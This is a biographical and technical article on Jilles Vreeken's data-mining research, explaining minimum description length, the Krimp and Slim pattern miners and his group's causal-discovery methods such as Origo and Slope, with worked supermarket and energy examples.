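# Jilles Vreeken: career and work, from data mining in Utrecht to a faculty post at CISPA

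## His career in outline and the ideas his work rests on

Jilles Vreeken is a Dutch computer scientist who leads the Exploratory Data Analysis (EDA) group at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a research center in the German state of Saarland. He develops methods that find patterns and causes in data and explain what machine-learning models have learned. He writes on his group's CISPA page, *Jilles Vreeken*, that he enjoys questions such as "what is going on in my data?" and "what is going on in my model?"

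CISPA gives his posts since the start of his doctorate as follows.

| Years | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2009 | Doctoral student | Utrecht University, the Netherlands |
| 2009–2013 | Postdoctoral researcher | University of Antwerp, Belgium |
| 2013–2018 | Independent research group leader | Cluster of Excellence on Multimodal Computing and Interaction (MMCI), Saarland University, Germany |
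| 2013–2022 | Senior researcher | Max Planck Institute for Informatics, Germany |
| Since 2018 | Tenured faculty | CISPA, Germany |

Vreeken held the Max Planck post throughout his time as a group leader at Saarland University and kept it for his first years at CISPA. The overlap makes sense because the three German institutions are neighbours with a history of joint work. MMCI was a research program at Saarland University that the German Research Foundation (DFG) funded from 2007 to 2019, and its applicants promised most of the money to junior research groups, according to the DFG's *Multimodal Computing and Interaction*. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics, on the same campus, does basic research in computer science and was a core partner in MMCI, according to its *History*. CISPA is a national center for research on cybersecurity and trustworthy AI, and it joined the Helmholtz Association,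 a German organization of large research centers, in 2017.

### Patterns and the pattern explosion

Vreeken's doctoral thesis was about making pattern mining useful. Pattern mining searches a database for regularities, called patterns, that nobody specified in advance. The simplest kind of pattern is an itemset, a set of items that occur together in records of the database. The usual example is a supermarket, where each record is a receipt and the items are products.

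Borgelt (2012), in *Frequent Item Set Mining*, defines the standard task by counting. The support of an itemset is the number of records that contain all of its items. The analyst chooses a minimum support, and an itemset is frequent if its support reaches that threshold. The job is then to find every frequent itemset. Take a shop with five receipts:

1. bread, butter, milk
2. bread, butter
3. bread, butter, milk, jam
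4. milk
5. bread, jam

Bread and butter occur together on receipts 1, 2 and 3, so the itemset {bread, butter} has support 3. With the threshold at 3, four itemsets are frequent: bread, butter and milk on their own, and the pair {bread, butter}. A shopkeeper would already know this. Lowering the threshold to 2 gives nine frequent itemsets, and lowering it to 1 gives fifteen, three times the number of receipts. These fifteen are all the combinations that four products allow, because receipt 3 contains all four.

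The pattern explosion is the flood of mostly redundant results that comes from asking for every pattern above a frequency threshold. The number of results grows exponentially with the size of a frequent itemset, because every smaller itemset inside it is also frequent, since a receipt that contains the whole also contains the part. A set of n products has 2^n − 1 non-empty subsets (counting itself), so a single frequent itemset of 20 products produces 1,048,575 results. The explosion occurs in ordinary test data. A wine dataset with 178 rows and 14 columns yields 2,276,446 itemsets, according to Vreeken's lecture *MDL for Pattern Mining* (2014). A mushroom dataset with 8,124 rows yields more than 5.5 billion.

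Most of the entries repeat one another. In the toy shop, {bread, milk}, {butter, milk} and {bread, butter, milk} all have support 2 and describe the same two receipts, 1 and 3. The list is also unstable. Deleting receipt 2 cuts the list at threshold 3 in half, leaving only {bread} and {milk}, although the customers' habits have hardly changed.

Tuning the threshold doesn't solve this problem. As Vreeken told his audience, a high threshold returns a few patterns that everybody knows, and a low one returns far too many. He traced the trouble to the question analysts ask. They ask for all patterns that meet some condition, but they want a small set that shows the structure of the data. A pattern's value then depends on the other patterns in the set. {butter, milk} may be a good finding on its own but add nothing to a set that already contains {bread, butter, milk}. Analysts therefore need a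 score for whole sets of patterns, and for that Vreeken turned to a principle from information theory.

### Minimum description length

The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, treats the best model as the one that gives the shortest total description of the model plus the data encoded with it. Given data D and a collection of candidate models, one picks the model M that minimises

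L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the number of bits it takes to describe the model and L(D | M) is the number of bits it takes to describe the data with the model's help.

A string that repeats "01" 500 times takes 1,000 bits to write out. The rule "print 01, 500 times" needs two bits for the pattern, nine for the number 500 in binary, and some overhead to specify the kind of rule, or roughly 30 bits in all. The exact figure depends on the language used to write the rules. The rule reproduces the string exactly, so L(D | M) is zero and the total stays at about 30 bits.

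If three of the 1,000 bits are flipped, the rule still takes 30 bits, but the description must also list the corrections. Pointing to one position among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so L(D | M) is now about 30 bits and the total about 60, still far fewer than the 1,000 bits in the string. On a string of 1,000 coin tosses, the same rule would be wrong at roughly 500 positions, and the list of corrections would take about 5,000 bits. The shortest description of that string is almost certainly the string itself.

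The corrections have to count toward the length of the description. Galbrun (2020), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining*, a survey of the field, explains that if a description could lose part of the data, nobody could tell whether it was short because the model had captured real structure or because information was missing. Galbrun also stresses that pattern miners use compression only to compare models. They need to know how long each description would be, but never have to write one.

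Regularities can be looser than a repeated "01". In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald (2004) considers a string of 10,000 bits with about four times as many 0s as 1s and no other visible order. It can also be compressed, because a code can use short codewords for common symbols and long ones for rare symbols. The ideal length for something with probability p is −log₂ p bits. A 0 with probability 0.8 takes about 0.32 bits and a 1 with probability 0.2 about 2.32, so 8,000 0s and 2,000 1s take around 7,200 bits instead of 10,000. (Fractions of a bit are harmless when only the lengths matter.) MDL is a tool for statistics because any model that assigns probabilities to data also assigns the data a code length.

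The sum in the formula guards against overfitting, the mistake of fitting a model to the noise in a dataset. Grünwald's example is fitting a curve to a scatter of points. A straight line has only two coefficients, so it takes few bits to describe, but it may miss the points badly, and correcting the errors takes more bits. For n points at different positions, some polynomial of degree n − 1 or lower passes through every one. It leaves no errors to correct, but it can need as many coefficients as there are points. The total is usually smallest for a fairly simple curve with small errors. Similarly, in the supermarket example, an itemset is worth including in the model only if it saves more bits in describing the receipts than it takes to describe the itemset itself.

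MDL is a practical substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string and then stops. Kolmogorov complexity would capture regularity of any kind. The digits of π look random, for example, but a short program generates them. However, no program can find the shortest program for every string, so MDL users restrict themselves to a class of models for which they can compute the lengths, and accept that they will miss regularities outside it.

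They also have to decide how to encode the models, and this is the weakest point of the approach. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another, so the result could be arbitrary. Galbrun calls this freedom both a blessing and a curse. A designer can deliberately give uninteresting patterns longer codes, but critics can then accuse the designer of biasing the result. The worry is most serious for small datasets. A given model's description length stays the same as the database grows, while the number of bits it saves increases with every record, so on a large database a modest change to the code should seldom change which model is chosen.

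One-part MDL, also known as refined MDL, is a partial remedy. It measures the data against a whole class of models at once and needs no separate code for the chosen model. It has strong guarantees of optimality but is feasible only for certain model classes. Pattern miners have another reason to keep two-part MDL, because they want to read the model as well as learn how much the data can be compressed. *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (2021), which Vreeken co-wrote, uses one-part MDL where possible and two-part MDL elsewhere.

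### Correlation, causes and confounders

A short description of the data can be useful without showing what would happen if someone changed something. Answering that question requires knowing what causes what. Vreeken's page at CISPA lists among his current topics how to discover causal dependencies from observational data, which are recorded without intervening, unlike data from an experiment. Inferring from data which variables cause which is called causal discovery.

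Suppose the supermarket's manager notes, for each of 100 past weeks, whether the shop advertised and whether sales were high.

| | High sales | Low sales |
|---|---|---|
| Shop advertised | 13 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Shop did not advertise | 11 weeks | 64 weeks |

Sales were high in 52% of the weeks with advertising and in about 15% of the weeks without. Advertising may raise sales, or high sales may lead the manager to buy advertising because there is money to spend.

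The counts fit both accounts equally well. If advertising comes first, it occurs with probability 25/100, and high sales follow with probability 13/25, so the probability of both is 13/100. If sales come first, they are high with probability 24/100, and advertising follows with probability 13/24, which again gives 13/100. The other three cells of the table agree in the same way. In general, P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y) for any two variables X and Y, so either order gives the same joint distribution. Another thousand weeks of records would make the percentages more precise but would not help determine the direction.

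It is also possible that neither variable causes the other. A confounder is a common cause of two variables that can make one look like the cause of the other. For example, if 20 of the 100 weeks fell in the holiday season, we can split the same records into those 20 weeks and the other 80.

| | High sales when the shop advertised | High sales when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday weeks | 12 of 15 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
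| Ordinary weeks | 1 of 10 (10%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |

Within each kind of week, advertising now makes no difference. Holidays both bring in shoppers and prompt the manager to advertise, which produces the entire gap between 52% and 15%. With other numbers, a confounder can instead hide a real effect.

The split was possible only because someone had recorded the season. Without a record of the confounder, the analyst has only the first table, and nothing in it shows that anything is missing. An experiment avoids this problem. If the manager tosses a coin each week to decide whether to advertise, neither the holidays nor the previous week's takings can influence the decision, and any difference in sales beyond chance must come from the advertising. But experiments are often too expensive or unethical, and they can't be run on weeks that have already passed.

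Much of this doesn't matter for prediction. Someone who knows that the shop advertised is right to expect higher sales, whatever the reason, as long as the manager's habits stay the same. According to the Helmholtz Association's short profile *Jilles Vreeken*, most AI systems base their predictions mainly on correlations of this sort. But if the manager doubles the advertising budget because of the forecast, those habits have changed and the forecast may no longer hold.

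Causal discovery from observational data requires an assumption about how causes produce their effects. With three or more variables, fairly mild assumptions can help narrow down the possible causes. Rain and a sprinkler, for example, both wet a lawn. If they are uncorrelated with each other but each correlates with wet grass, then wet grass is unlikely to cause either, since that would normally make the two correlated. Two variables alone provide no such clue, so the assumption has to concern the relation between them, for example that the effect is a simple function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause. Such an assumption may be false in a given case, and the data may not reveal it. Vreeken writes that he wants to answer exploratory questions "without having to make unnecessary or unjustified assumptions", but inferring cause and effect always requires some assumption,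 and justifying it is harder than showing that one is needed.

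## Utrecht and Antwerp, to 2013: choosing a few patterns by compression

Vreeken's first listed publication, from 2002, when he was a student at Utrecht University, is an introductory report on spiking neural networks, whose artificial neurons exchange brief pulses much as nerve cells do. In his 2004 master's thesis, he studied liquid state machines as a way to recognise patterns that unfold over time. These machines send a signal through a fixed random network of spiking neurons and train only a simple readout on the resulting activity. That year he also co-wrote two papers on city traffic and traffic-light control.

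Vreeken moved to databases for his doctorate. Arno Siebes, Utrecht's professor of Algorithmic Data Analysis, supervised him, and he worked alongside Matthijs van Leeuwen. The two students had already written a workshop paper on neural circuits together in 2003. Vreeken finished his thesis, *Making Pattern Mining Useful*, in December 2009, according to a short biography from his Antwerp years. Van Leeuwen defended his own two months later, and Vreeken was one of his two paranymphs, the attendants at a Dutch doctoral defence. Both theses build on an algorithm called Krimp, and the joint paper about it is a chapter of van Leeuwen's thesis, *Patterns that Matter* (2010).

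### How Krimp works

Krimp (Dutch for "to shrink") uses MDL to pick a small set of itemsets from the huge number that pattern mining can return. Vreeken, van Leeuwen and Siebes published a first version in 2006, before the method had that name, and described it in full in *KRIMP* (2011).

The model is a code table, a two-column list with itemsets on the left and a code for each on the right. It always includes every single item, so that it can describe any record. Take a shop with six receipts:

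1. bread, butter, milk
2. bread, butter, milk
3. bread, butter, jam
4. bread, butter, jam
5. jam, milk
6. jam, milk

To describe a receipt, Krimp reads down the code table, which lists longer itemsets first and, among those of equal length, more frequent ones first. It takes the first itemset that fits entirely inside the receipt, crosses off those products, and carries on with whatever is left. The itemsets it takes are the receipt's cover, and they never overlap. An itemset's usage is the number of receipts whose cover includes it, and its code has length

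−log₂(usage / total usage)

where the total runs over the whole code table.

Krimp starts with single products only. Each of the four occurs on four receipts, so each has a usage of 4 out of 16 and a code of 2 bits. The receipts take 16 × 2 = 32 bits. The code table adds the bits needed to spell out each itemset in these starting codes, plus the length of each itemset's own code. That is 2 + 2 bits for each product, or 16 in all, for a total of 48 bits.

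Krimp then tries the candidates one at a time, starting with those with the highest support and, among those with equal support, the longest. It keeps a candidate only if adding it reduces the total length, and otherwise discards it permanently.

The first candidate is {bread, butter}, with support 4. It covers part of receipts 1 to 4, and milk and jam cover the rest. The pair, milk and jam each have a usage of 4 out of 12, so each code takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Bread and butter on their own have a usage of zero and no longer count toward the total. The receipts take 12 × 1.58 = 19.0 bits and the code table takes 12.8, so the total drops to 31.8 bits and the pair stays in the table.

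| Patterns in the code table, besides single products | Receipts (bits) | Code table (bits) | Total (bits) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 16.0 | 48.0 | Start |
| {bread, butter} | 19.0 | 12.8 | 31.8 | Keep |
| {bread, butter}, {bread, butter, jam} | 19.2 | 22.3 | 41.5 | Discard the new one |
| {bread, butter}, {bread, butter, milk} | 19.2 | 22.3 | 41.5 | Discard the new one |
| {bread, butter}, {jam, milk} | 19.2 | 20.3 | 39.5 | Discard the new one |

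The other four candidates are pairs such as {bread, jam}. They are never used, because {bread, butter} is higher in the table and covers the bread or the butter first. Krimp rejects them because they don't lower the total, which stays at 31.8. It returns only one of the eight combinations of products that occur in this shop.

A new pattern may be used in place of older ones, so after each acceptance Krimp rechecks the patterns whose usage has fallen and removes any that now add more bits to the code table than they save in the records. In the 2011 paper's example, five of eight records consist of the items A, B and C. The pair {A, B} enters the code table early, and then {A, B, C} covers most of the records that used it. Removing the pair lengthens the description of the records from 12.4 bits to 12.9 but shortens the table, so the total falls from 33 bits to 26.

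### What it found

Vreeken and colleagues ran Krimp on 27 datasets. The last column below gives the total length as a percentage of the records' length when encoded with single-item codes alone.

| Dataset | Records | Candidates | Patterns kept | Compressed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 8,124 | 5,574,930,437 | 442 | 20.6% |
| Letter recognition | 20,000 | 580,968,767 | 1,780 | 35.7% |
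| Adult | 48,842 | 58,461,763 | 1,303 | 24.4% |
| Wine | 178 | 2,276,446 | 63 | 77.4% |
| Retail | 88,162 | 4,106,008 | 6,264 | 97.7% |

The Mushroom run took under four hours. On Retail, Krimp cut four million candidates to about six thousand patterns, but these save hardly any bits, so the reduction alone is not a good measure of the method. Vreeken and colleagues attribute the poor compression to sparse data, in which each record contains only a tiny share of the possible items and there is little structure to find.

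A short list of patterns may not reflect anything real in the data, so they checked by shuffling three datasets 1,000 times each. The shuffling kept the size of every record and the frequency of every item but broke up the associations between items. The Nursery dataset compressed to 45.5% before shuffling and to 77.5% on average afterward, and the other two also compressed much better before shuffling.

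They also used Krimp to classify records. They built one code table per class and assigned each new record to the class whose table gave it the shortest description. Across 19 datasets, this method was right 84.5% of the time on average. Support vector machines, a standard method, scored the same, and the decision-tree method C4.5 scored 87.0%. Krimp's figure is probably slightly too high, because they tried several combinations of code tables on each dataset and reported the most accurate. The result is still impressive, given that nobody had selected the patterns for prediction.

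In another test, Vreeken and colleagues removed from the candidate list every pattern Krimp had chosen, then ran Krimp again. On the Nursery dataset, the compressed size rose only from 45.5% to 46.0%, and results were similar on the other four datasets. They take this as a sign of stability, and the compressed size was stable. But the result also means that two lists with no pattern in common can describe the same data about equally well, so an analyst shouldn't read Krimp's list as the only right one.

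### Two objections, and Slim

Krimp's search is heuristic, so it isn't guaranteed to find the best code table. For the six receipts, a table containing {bread, butter, milk}, {bread, butter, jam} and {jam, milk} would encode each receipt with a single code. The receipts would take 9.5 bits and the table 20.8, for a total of 30.3, compared with Krimp's 31.8. Krimp can't find this table because it adds patterns one at a time, and each of these three makes the total longer when added alone. More data wouldn't help. With ten copies of every receipt, Krimp would still stop at {bread, butter}, with a total of 203 bits against 116 for the better table.

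The example is contrived, and it is hard to say how much compression the shortcut loses on real data, because nobody can compute the optimum for comparison. Even a single record over six items allows about 4.9 × 10⁸⁷ combinations of code table and reading order. Vreeken and colleagues instead varied the order in which Krimp tries candidates and the order in which it reads the code table. Their standard orders gave an average compressed size of 44.2%, compared with 43.7% for the best of 20 combinations and 50.8% when both orders were random. The standard orders are therefore sensible, but all 20 combinations use the same one-at-a-time search, so the comparison doesn't show how close Krimp gets to the optimum.

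The other objection is that Krimp's candidate patterns must be mined first, which brings back the pattern explosion it was meant to solve. A lower support threshold gives better code tables but can produce more candidates than a computer can store. On Accidents, a dataset of 340,183 records, the threshold had to stay at 50,000, which excluded patterns that occur in fewer than about 15% of the records.

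Smets and Vreeken, in *Slim* (2012), removed the need for a ready-made list. Koen Smets was a doctoral researcher in Antwerp, and "slim" is Dutch for "smart". Their algorithm builds candidates as it goes:

1. Start with single items, as Krimp does.
2. Look for pairs of itemsets in the code table that often occur together in the covers, and treat the union of each pair as a candidate.
3. Estimate how many bits each candidate would save, assuming that only the usages of the two parts and their union will change.
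4. Test the most promising candidate exactly, by covering the data with it. Keep it if the total falls, and prune as before.
5. Repeat with the new covers until no candidate helps.

In the example shop, the first candidate would be {bread, butter}, because those two items appear together on four receipts and every other pair appears together on two. The method builds longer patterns from shorter ones over a few rounds.

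Slim compressed 18 of 19 datasets better than Krimp, and the compressed size was 11 percentage points lower on average. On Accidents, the compressed size was 31.1% with Slim and 55.1% with Krimp. On Mushroom, Slim tested about 16,000 candidates instead of 5.6 billion, ended with 340 patterns instead of 442, and compressed the data slightly better. Slim reached Krimp's level of compression sooner than Krimp did on 16 of the datasets, though it didn't always finish sooner.

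This settles the objection about candidates but only partly answers the one about the search. Smets and Vreeken compared Slim with two much slower algorithms that calculate the exact saving for every available candidate at each step and choose the best. On the Adult dataset, one took a week and the other two months, while Slim took 35 minutes. On ten small datasets, the better of the two reached an average compressed size of 36.5%, compared with 36.8% for Slim and 40.1% for Krimp. Slim is therefore nearly as good as a thorough greedy search, but it is still greedy, and on the six receipts it would stop at 31.8 bits, as Krimp does.

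Two of their case studies show how such patterns can be used. One used data from Antwerp University Hospital on screening newborns for MCADD, a rare metabolic disorder. A record that takes unusually many bits to describe is probably an outlier, and all eight known cases were among the 15 records that took the most bits. The other used abstracts from a data-mining conference. Slim found phrases familiar in the field, such as "support vector machines", but also a string of word stems about Jane Goodall and chimpanzees. Those words were rare elsewhere and occurred together, so using a single code for all of them saves bits. Someone who wanted only the main themes of the conference would have to set a minimum support to exclude that pattern.

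### The Antwerp circle and three prizes

Vreeken worked on Slim while on a postdoctoral fellowship from the Research Foundation – Flanders, in Antwerp's Advanced Database Research and Modelling group. Much of his work there applied compression to other kinds of data. With Nikolaj Tatti, a colleague in Antwerp, he summarised sequences of events, where order matters. According to Vreeken's 2014 lecture, their method picked out "take oath" and "army navy" from presidential addresses. With Pauli Miettinen he used MDL to decide how many factors to use in Boolean matrix factorisation, which rebuilds a table of 0s and 1s from a few overlapping blocks. They published one version as a report of the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in 2012, the year before Vreeken moved there. Vreeken, Tatti and Bart Goethals organised a workshop on useful patterns in 2010, and the following year Goethals helped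 build a tool for exploring patterns visually.

His first prize from this period was the best student paper award at the European machine-learning and data-mining conference ECML PKDD in 2009, for *Identifying the Components*, work done at Utrecht with van Leeuwen and Siebes. The paper addresses databases that mix several populations, such as a supermarket's receipts from students and pensioners, who buy different things. The method divides the records into groups, gives each group its own code table, and looks for the division with the smallest total length. It also uses MDL to choose the number of groups.

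In 2010 his thesis was runner-up for the doctoral dissertation award of SIGKDD, the data-mining group of the Association for Computing Machinery.

*Tell me what I need to know* (Mampaey, Tatti and Vreeken, 2011) won the 2011 prize, the best student paper award at KDD, SIGKDD's annual conference. Its method starts from what the analyst already knows. It builds a model that matches the known frequencies and assumes as little else as possible, finds the itemset that this model predicts worst, adds it to what is known, and repeats. Someone who knows only that bread and butter each appear on four of the six receipts would expect to see both on about 2.7 of them. They appear together on four, so the method adds {bread, butter} to what is known and looks for the next itemset. Smets and Vreeken note that such models take so long to compute that they allow only high-level summaries.

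### Finding where an epidemic began

*Spotting Culprits in Epidemics* (2012), written with B. Aditya Prakash and Christos Faloutsos, is the furthest of Vreeken's joint work from shopping baskets. The three ask whether, once an infection has been spreading through a large network for some time, a single snapshot of who is infected is enough to tell where it started and from how many places. They use the Susceptible-Infected model, in which an infected node stays infected and may infect its neighbours.

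MDL suits this problem because the number of starting points, or seeds, is unknown. The model consists of a set of seeds and a "ripple", a step-by-step account of how the infection spread from them to every infected node in the snapshot. Naming more seeds takes more bits but can shorten the description of the ripple. In a network of 1,000 nodes, naming one seed takes about 10 bits and naming two takes about 19, so a second seed has to save at least nine bits in the ripple. It would easily do so if the infection formed two separate clusters, but not if it formed one compact cluster.

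Their algorithm, NetSleuth, uses this score to choose the number of seeds. To find the seeds, it looks for central nodes but penalises those with many healthy neighbours, because a node infected from the start would have had the most time to infect its neighbours. Prakash, Vreeken and Faloutsos answer yes to their question, since NetSleuth finds both the seeds and their number. Its running time is linear in the size of the network, according to lecture slides at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics.

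But the answer depends on an accurate snapshot. Real case counts miss people, and a missed case looks the same as a healthy neighbour, so it can wrongly rule out the true source of the infection. *Hidden Hazards* (2015), by Sundareisan, Vreeken and Prakash, addresses this by using MDL to recover the missed infections and the sources together.

### A book for Siebes

In 2025, Vreeken and van Leeuwen edited *Challenges and Algorithms for Knowledge Discovery from Data*, a book of essays dedicated to Siebes on his 67th birthday. According to the summary on CISPA's site, the use of MDL for pattern mining is Siebes's most impactful contribution. Galbrun describes the methods that stem from Krimp as one of the thickest branches of the field. Siebes has retired from his chair after 25 years as a professor but continues to do research. In Utrecht University's *Emeritus professor Arno Siebes has no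 plans to stop*, he describes his emeritus role as that of a volunteer.

The editors' own chapter, "Snor: Simpler Descriptions through Overlapping Patterns", revisits the original Krimp's restriction against overlapping patterns. In 2011 the editors had expected that overlap might give shorter descriptions, but ruled it out because they saw no fast way to search for overlapping patterns.

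## Saarbrücken from 2013: his own research group and telling cause from effect

Vreeken moved to Saarbrücken in 2013 to lead an independent research group at MMCI. This became the EDA group, whose early papers list both Saarland University and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics as its address. Two doctoral students, Kailash Budhathoki and Alexander Marx, did much of the early work on telling cause from effect with him. Panagiotis Mandros and Mario Boley worked with him on measuring how strongly variables depend on each other.

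### A cause and its mechanism

To tell cause from effect in data on two variables, Vreeken's group relies on an assumption that Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf postulated in 2010. Under this assumption, the distribution of a cause contains no information about the mechanism that produces the effect.

Budhathoki and Vreeken illustrate this in *Origo* with a solar cell, where sunlight causes electricity. Moving the cell into the shade changes how much light it gets, but not how much power it makes from a given amount of light. Using a more efficient cell changes how much power it makes from that light without affecting how much light it gets. It is much harder to change the distribution of the power output without also changing the relation from power back to light.

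Janzing and Schölkopf stated the postulate in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, K. If X causes Y, then, up to a constant,

K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) ≤ K(P(Y)) + K(P(X | Y))

Both sides describe the same joint distribution, but the left side describes the cause first and then the effect given the cause. In the wrong direction, the two parts share information, so the description includes some of it twice. In some cases the two directions look alike, such as when the relation is a straight line and both the cause and the noise follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

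Nobody can compute K, so Vreeken's group replaces it with description lengths under MDL. They compare

L(X) + L(Y | X) with L(Y) + L(X | Y)

and infer that the variable described first in the shorter total is the cause. Each L includes the bits for a model and for the data given that model. The comparison assumes that there is no confounder.

### Origo and a compressor from 2008

Vreeken's first causal method, from 2015, used a different score. For each of two variables, it calculated the fraction by which knowing that variable shortens the description of the other, then compared the two fractions. Budhathoki and Vreeken later found that this score tends to pick the more complex variable as the cause.

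In *Causal Inference by Compression* (2016), they compared the full totals instead and introduced Origo (Latin for "origin"). Origo works on binary data, such as a table showing which products are on which receipts. It reuses Pack, a pattern-mining compressor that Vreeken and Tatti published in 2008. Like Krimp, Pack finds itemsets by compression, but its model is a set of decision trees, one per column. A tree might predict whether butter is on a receipt from whether bread and jam are.

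Budhathoki and Vreeken wanted Pack's trees rather than its itemsets, because the trees show which columns help to describe which others. To measure the direction from X to Y, they changed Pack's search so that trees for the columns of X could use only other columns of X, while trees for the columns of Y could use columns of both X and Y. They then swapped the roles of X and Y and compared the totals.

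On synthetic data with three columns on each side, Origo's accuracy rose towards 90% as the dependence grew stronger. In one pair the two totals differed by 75.8 bits, while in 500 shuffled copies they differed by a small fraction of a bit. The test favoured Origo because the data came from decision trees, which Origo also uses. The same two researchers introduced a faster method for pairs of single discrete variables in *MDL for Causal Inference on Discrete Data* (2017), and Budhathoki wrote his thesis on the subject, *Causal Inference on Discrete Data* (2020).

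### How Slope works

Marx and Vreeken (2017), in *Telling Cause from Effect using MDL-based Local and Global Regression*, applied the idea to pairs of numeric variables. Their algorithm, Slope, computes the total for X → Y as follows:

1. Scale both variables to the same range and find the resolution of each, τ, which is the smallest difference between two of its values.
2. Count −log₂ τ bits per record for X, as if all its values were equally likely.
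3. Fit one global function that predicts Y from X. It can be linear, quadratic, cubic, exponential or reciprocal. Count the bits for the function and for its errors, using a Gaussian code for the errors.
4. For each value of X that occurs more than once, try adding a local function for those records alone. Keep it only if the total falls. All local functions must be of the same type.

It then repeats the procedure with X and Y swapped.

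Suppose a building uses the most energy on very cold and very hot days and the least on mild ones. We have 100 days of records, with temperature and energy use both scaled to run from about 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. Temperatures are spread evenly over the range, and energy use follows a U-shaped curve with a typical error of 0.05.

A quadratic function of temperature predicts energy use well. Predicting temperature from energy use is harder, because high use could mean a cold day or a hot one. The best single prediction is always a mild day, with a typical error of 0.29.

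| Part of the description | Temperature, then energy use (bits) | Energy use, then temperature (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First variable | 997 | 997 |
| Function | about 75 | about 50 |
| Errors | 769 | 1,022 |
| Total | about 1,841 | about 2,069 |

The quadratic function has one more coefficient than a straight line and takes about 25 more bits to describe, but it shortens the description of the errors by 253 bits. Slope therefore correctly infers that temperature is the cause. Marx and Vreeken also use the gap to test significance. Half of it is 114 bits here, so the probability of so large an advantage arising by chance is at most 2⁻¹¹⁴. The example is easy because a U-shaped curve has no inverse. With a curve that always rises, the gap is usually smaller.

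Local functions matter when a few values of X each go with many values of Y. Suppose a machine has four settings, with 25 readings at each, spread evenly between a low and a high value. A global function can only pass through the middle of each group, which leaves the whole spread as error. Slope sorts the 25 readings in a group, places them at equal intervals along an artificial axis and fits a function to them. A straight line fits almost perfectly. In the other direction, predicting the setting from the reading, most readings occur only once, so there are no groups to sort.

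### Slope's accuracy

Marx and Vreeken tested Slope on the Tübingen benchmark, which then contained 98 pairs of real numeric variables with a known causal direction. Slope identified the correct direction for 82.4% of the pairs, weighted as the benchmark specifies, while the four rival methods scored between 56% and 71%. It was correct on all 32 pairs with the highest confidence scores and on 90% of the top 74. Slope took about 25 minutes to run on the full benchmark, and the slowest rival took 13 days.

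Without local functions, its accuracy fell to 72.1%, about level with the best rival. Local functions help most when the cause has few distinct values, and in this benchmark the causes tend to have fewer than the effects. Some of the ten-point gain may therefore come from how people recorded the variables rather than from the mechanisms.

Marx and Vreeken also tested Slope on 82 semiconductor materials. They paired an energy difference between two crystal structures with each of ten physical features that, according to experts, influence it. Slope got nine of the ten causal directions right, while one competing method got all ten. Slope's one mistake was also its only statistically insignificant result.

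### The objection about the cause

In *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (April 2026), Brogueira and Figueiredo argue that Slope and similar methods misjudge the description length of the cause. In ordinary regression, L(X) is the same for every candidate model and can be ignored. But L(X) and L(Y) should both matter when the question is which variable is the cause. Slope encodes each variable using only its resolution, not the shape of its distribution, so it chooses a direction by comparing L(Y | X) and L(X | Y).

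They tested this by predicting the direction from L(X) − L(Y) alone and scoring the predictions by AUROC, on which guessing gets 50%. On the Tübingen benchmark, Slope's version of this difference scored 53.7%, and the full method scored 80.5%.

Slope's formulas support them. Encoding the errors in Y also adds −log₂ τ bits per record, where τ is Y's resolution, so each total contains one such term for X and one for Y. These terms cancel when the totals are compared, so the inferred direction depends only on the functions and the sizes of their errors. Marx and Vreeken had themselves written in 2017 that L(X) and L(Y) mostly normalise the score. They chose the uniform code because they didn't know how the variables were distributed and wanted to avoid bias.

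Brogueira and Figueiredo's alternative, RDMDL, counts the bits needed to describe the cause at the level of detail of a well-chosen histogram. Its cause term is informative on its own, but the full method isn't clearly better than Slope. Its AUROC is slightly higher, at 82.0%, but its accuracy is slightly lower, at 71.9% compared with 73.3% for Slope in their rerun. They also report that the two parts of their score don't reinforce each other as the theory predicts. So the objection is a sound criticism of how Slope applies the theory, but correcting the fault has so far brought little gain in accuracy.

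Their results for Slope on synthetic data are more worrying. On five datasets from a 2020 benchmark, it was right only 7% to 28% of the time, far worse than guessing, while another MDL-based method was right every time. RDMDL did much worse than guessing on two of these datasets and no better than guessing on the rest. In 2017, Slope had reached 100% accuracy in most of the settings that Marx and Vreeken generated themselves. A method's accuracy evidently depends heavily on whether its assumptions match the data.

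### What the 2021 proof covers

Marx and Vreeken (2021), in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, had addressed another gap between theory and practice. Janzing and Schölkopf's postulate compares only the complexities of the true distributions, but an MDL total also includes the data. The shortest description of two pieces of data has essentially the same length whichever comes first, so adding the data carelessly could hide the difference between the two directions, on which the inference depends.

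They proved that it need not. If the model is the true distribution, the expected total for X → Y is, up to a constant,

K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) + H(X, Y)

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair, the average number of bits that the data take under the best possible code. The entropy is the same in both directions, so it drops out of the comparison and leaves the original postulate. They add a condition for anyone designing a code, which is that the description of the mechanism must not draw on the data of the variable described first. Otherwise the saving in the wrong direction can cancel the difference.

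The proof justifies using two-part MDL for this purpose, but it concerns ideal descriptions of the true distributions. It therefore doesn't address Brogueira and Figueiredo's complaint that Slope's code for the cause is a poor approximation of such a description. If anything, the proof strengthens their case, since K(P(X)) is one of only two terms that can differ between the directions. The proof also assumes the postulate rather than testing it.

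### Confounders and selection bias

The group went on from pairs of variables to larger problems. In 2021, Osman Mian, Marx and Vreeken used an MDL score to find whole networks of causes. Later methods handle sequences of events and time series whose causal relations change over time.

These methods still need a way to handle confounders. Marx and Vreeken had listed this as future work in the Slope paper, and David Kaltenpoth made it the subject of his doctorate. In 2019 he and Vreeken used MDL to judge whether two variables are causally related or share a hidden common cause. In 2023 they published two papers on finding causal networks despite hidden confounders and one on detecting selection bias.

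Selection bias arises when the variables under study affect which records end up in the data. In the supermarket's 100 weeks, high sales were more common when the shop advertised. If the 64 weeks with neither advertising nor high sales were removed, sales would be high in 52% of the weeks with advertising and in all the remaining weeks without it, so advertising would appear to reduce sales.

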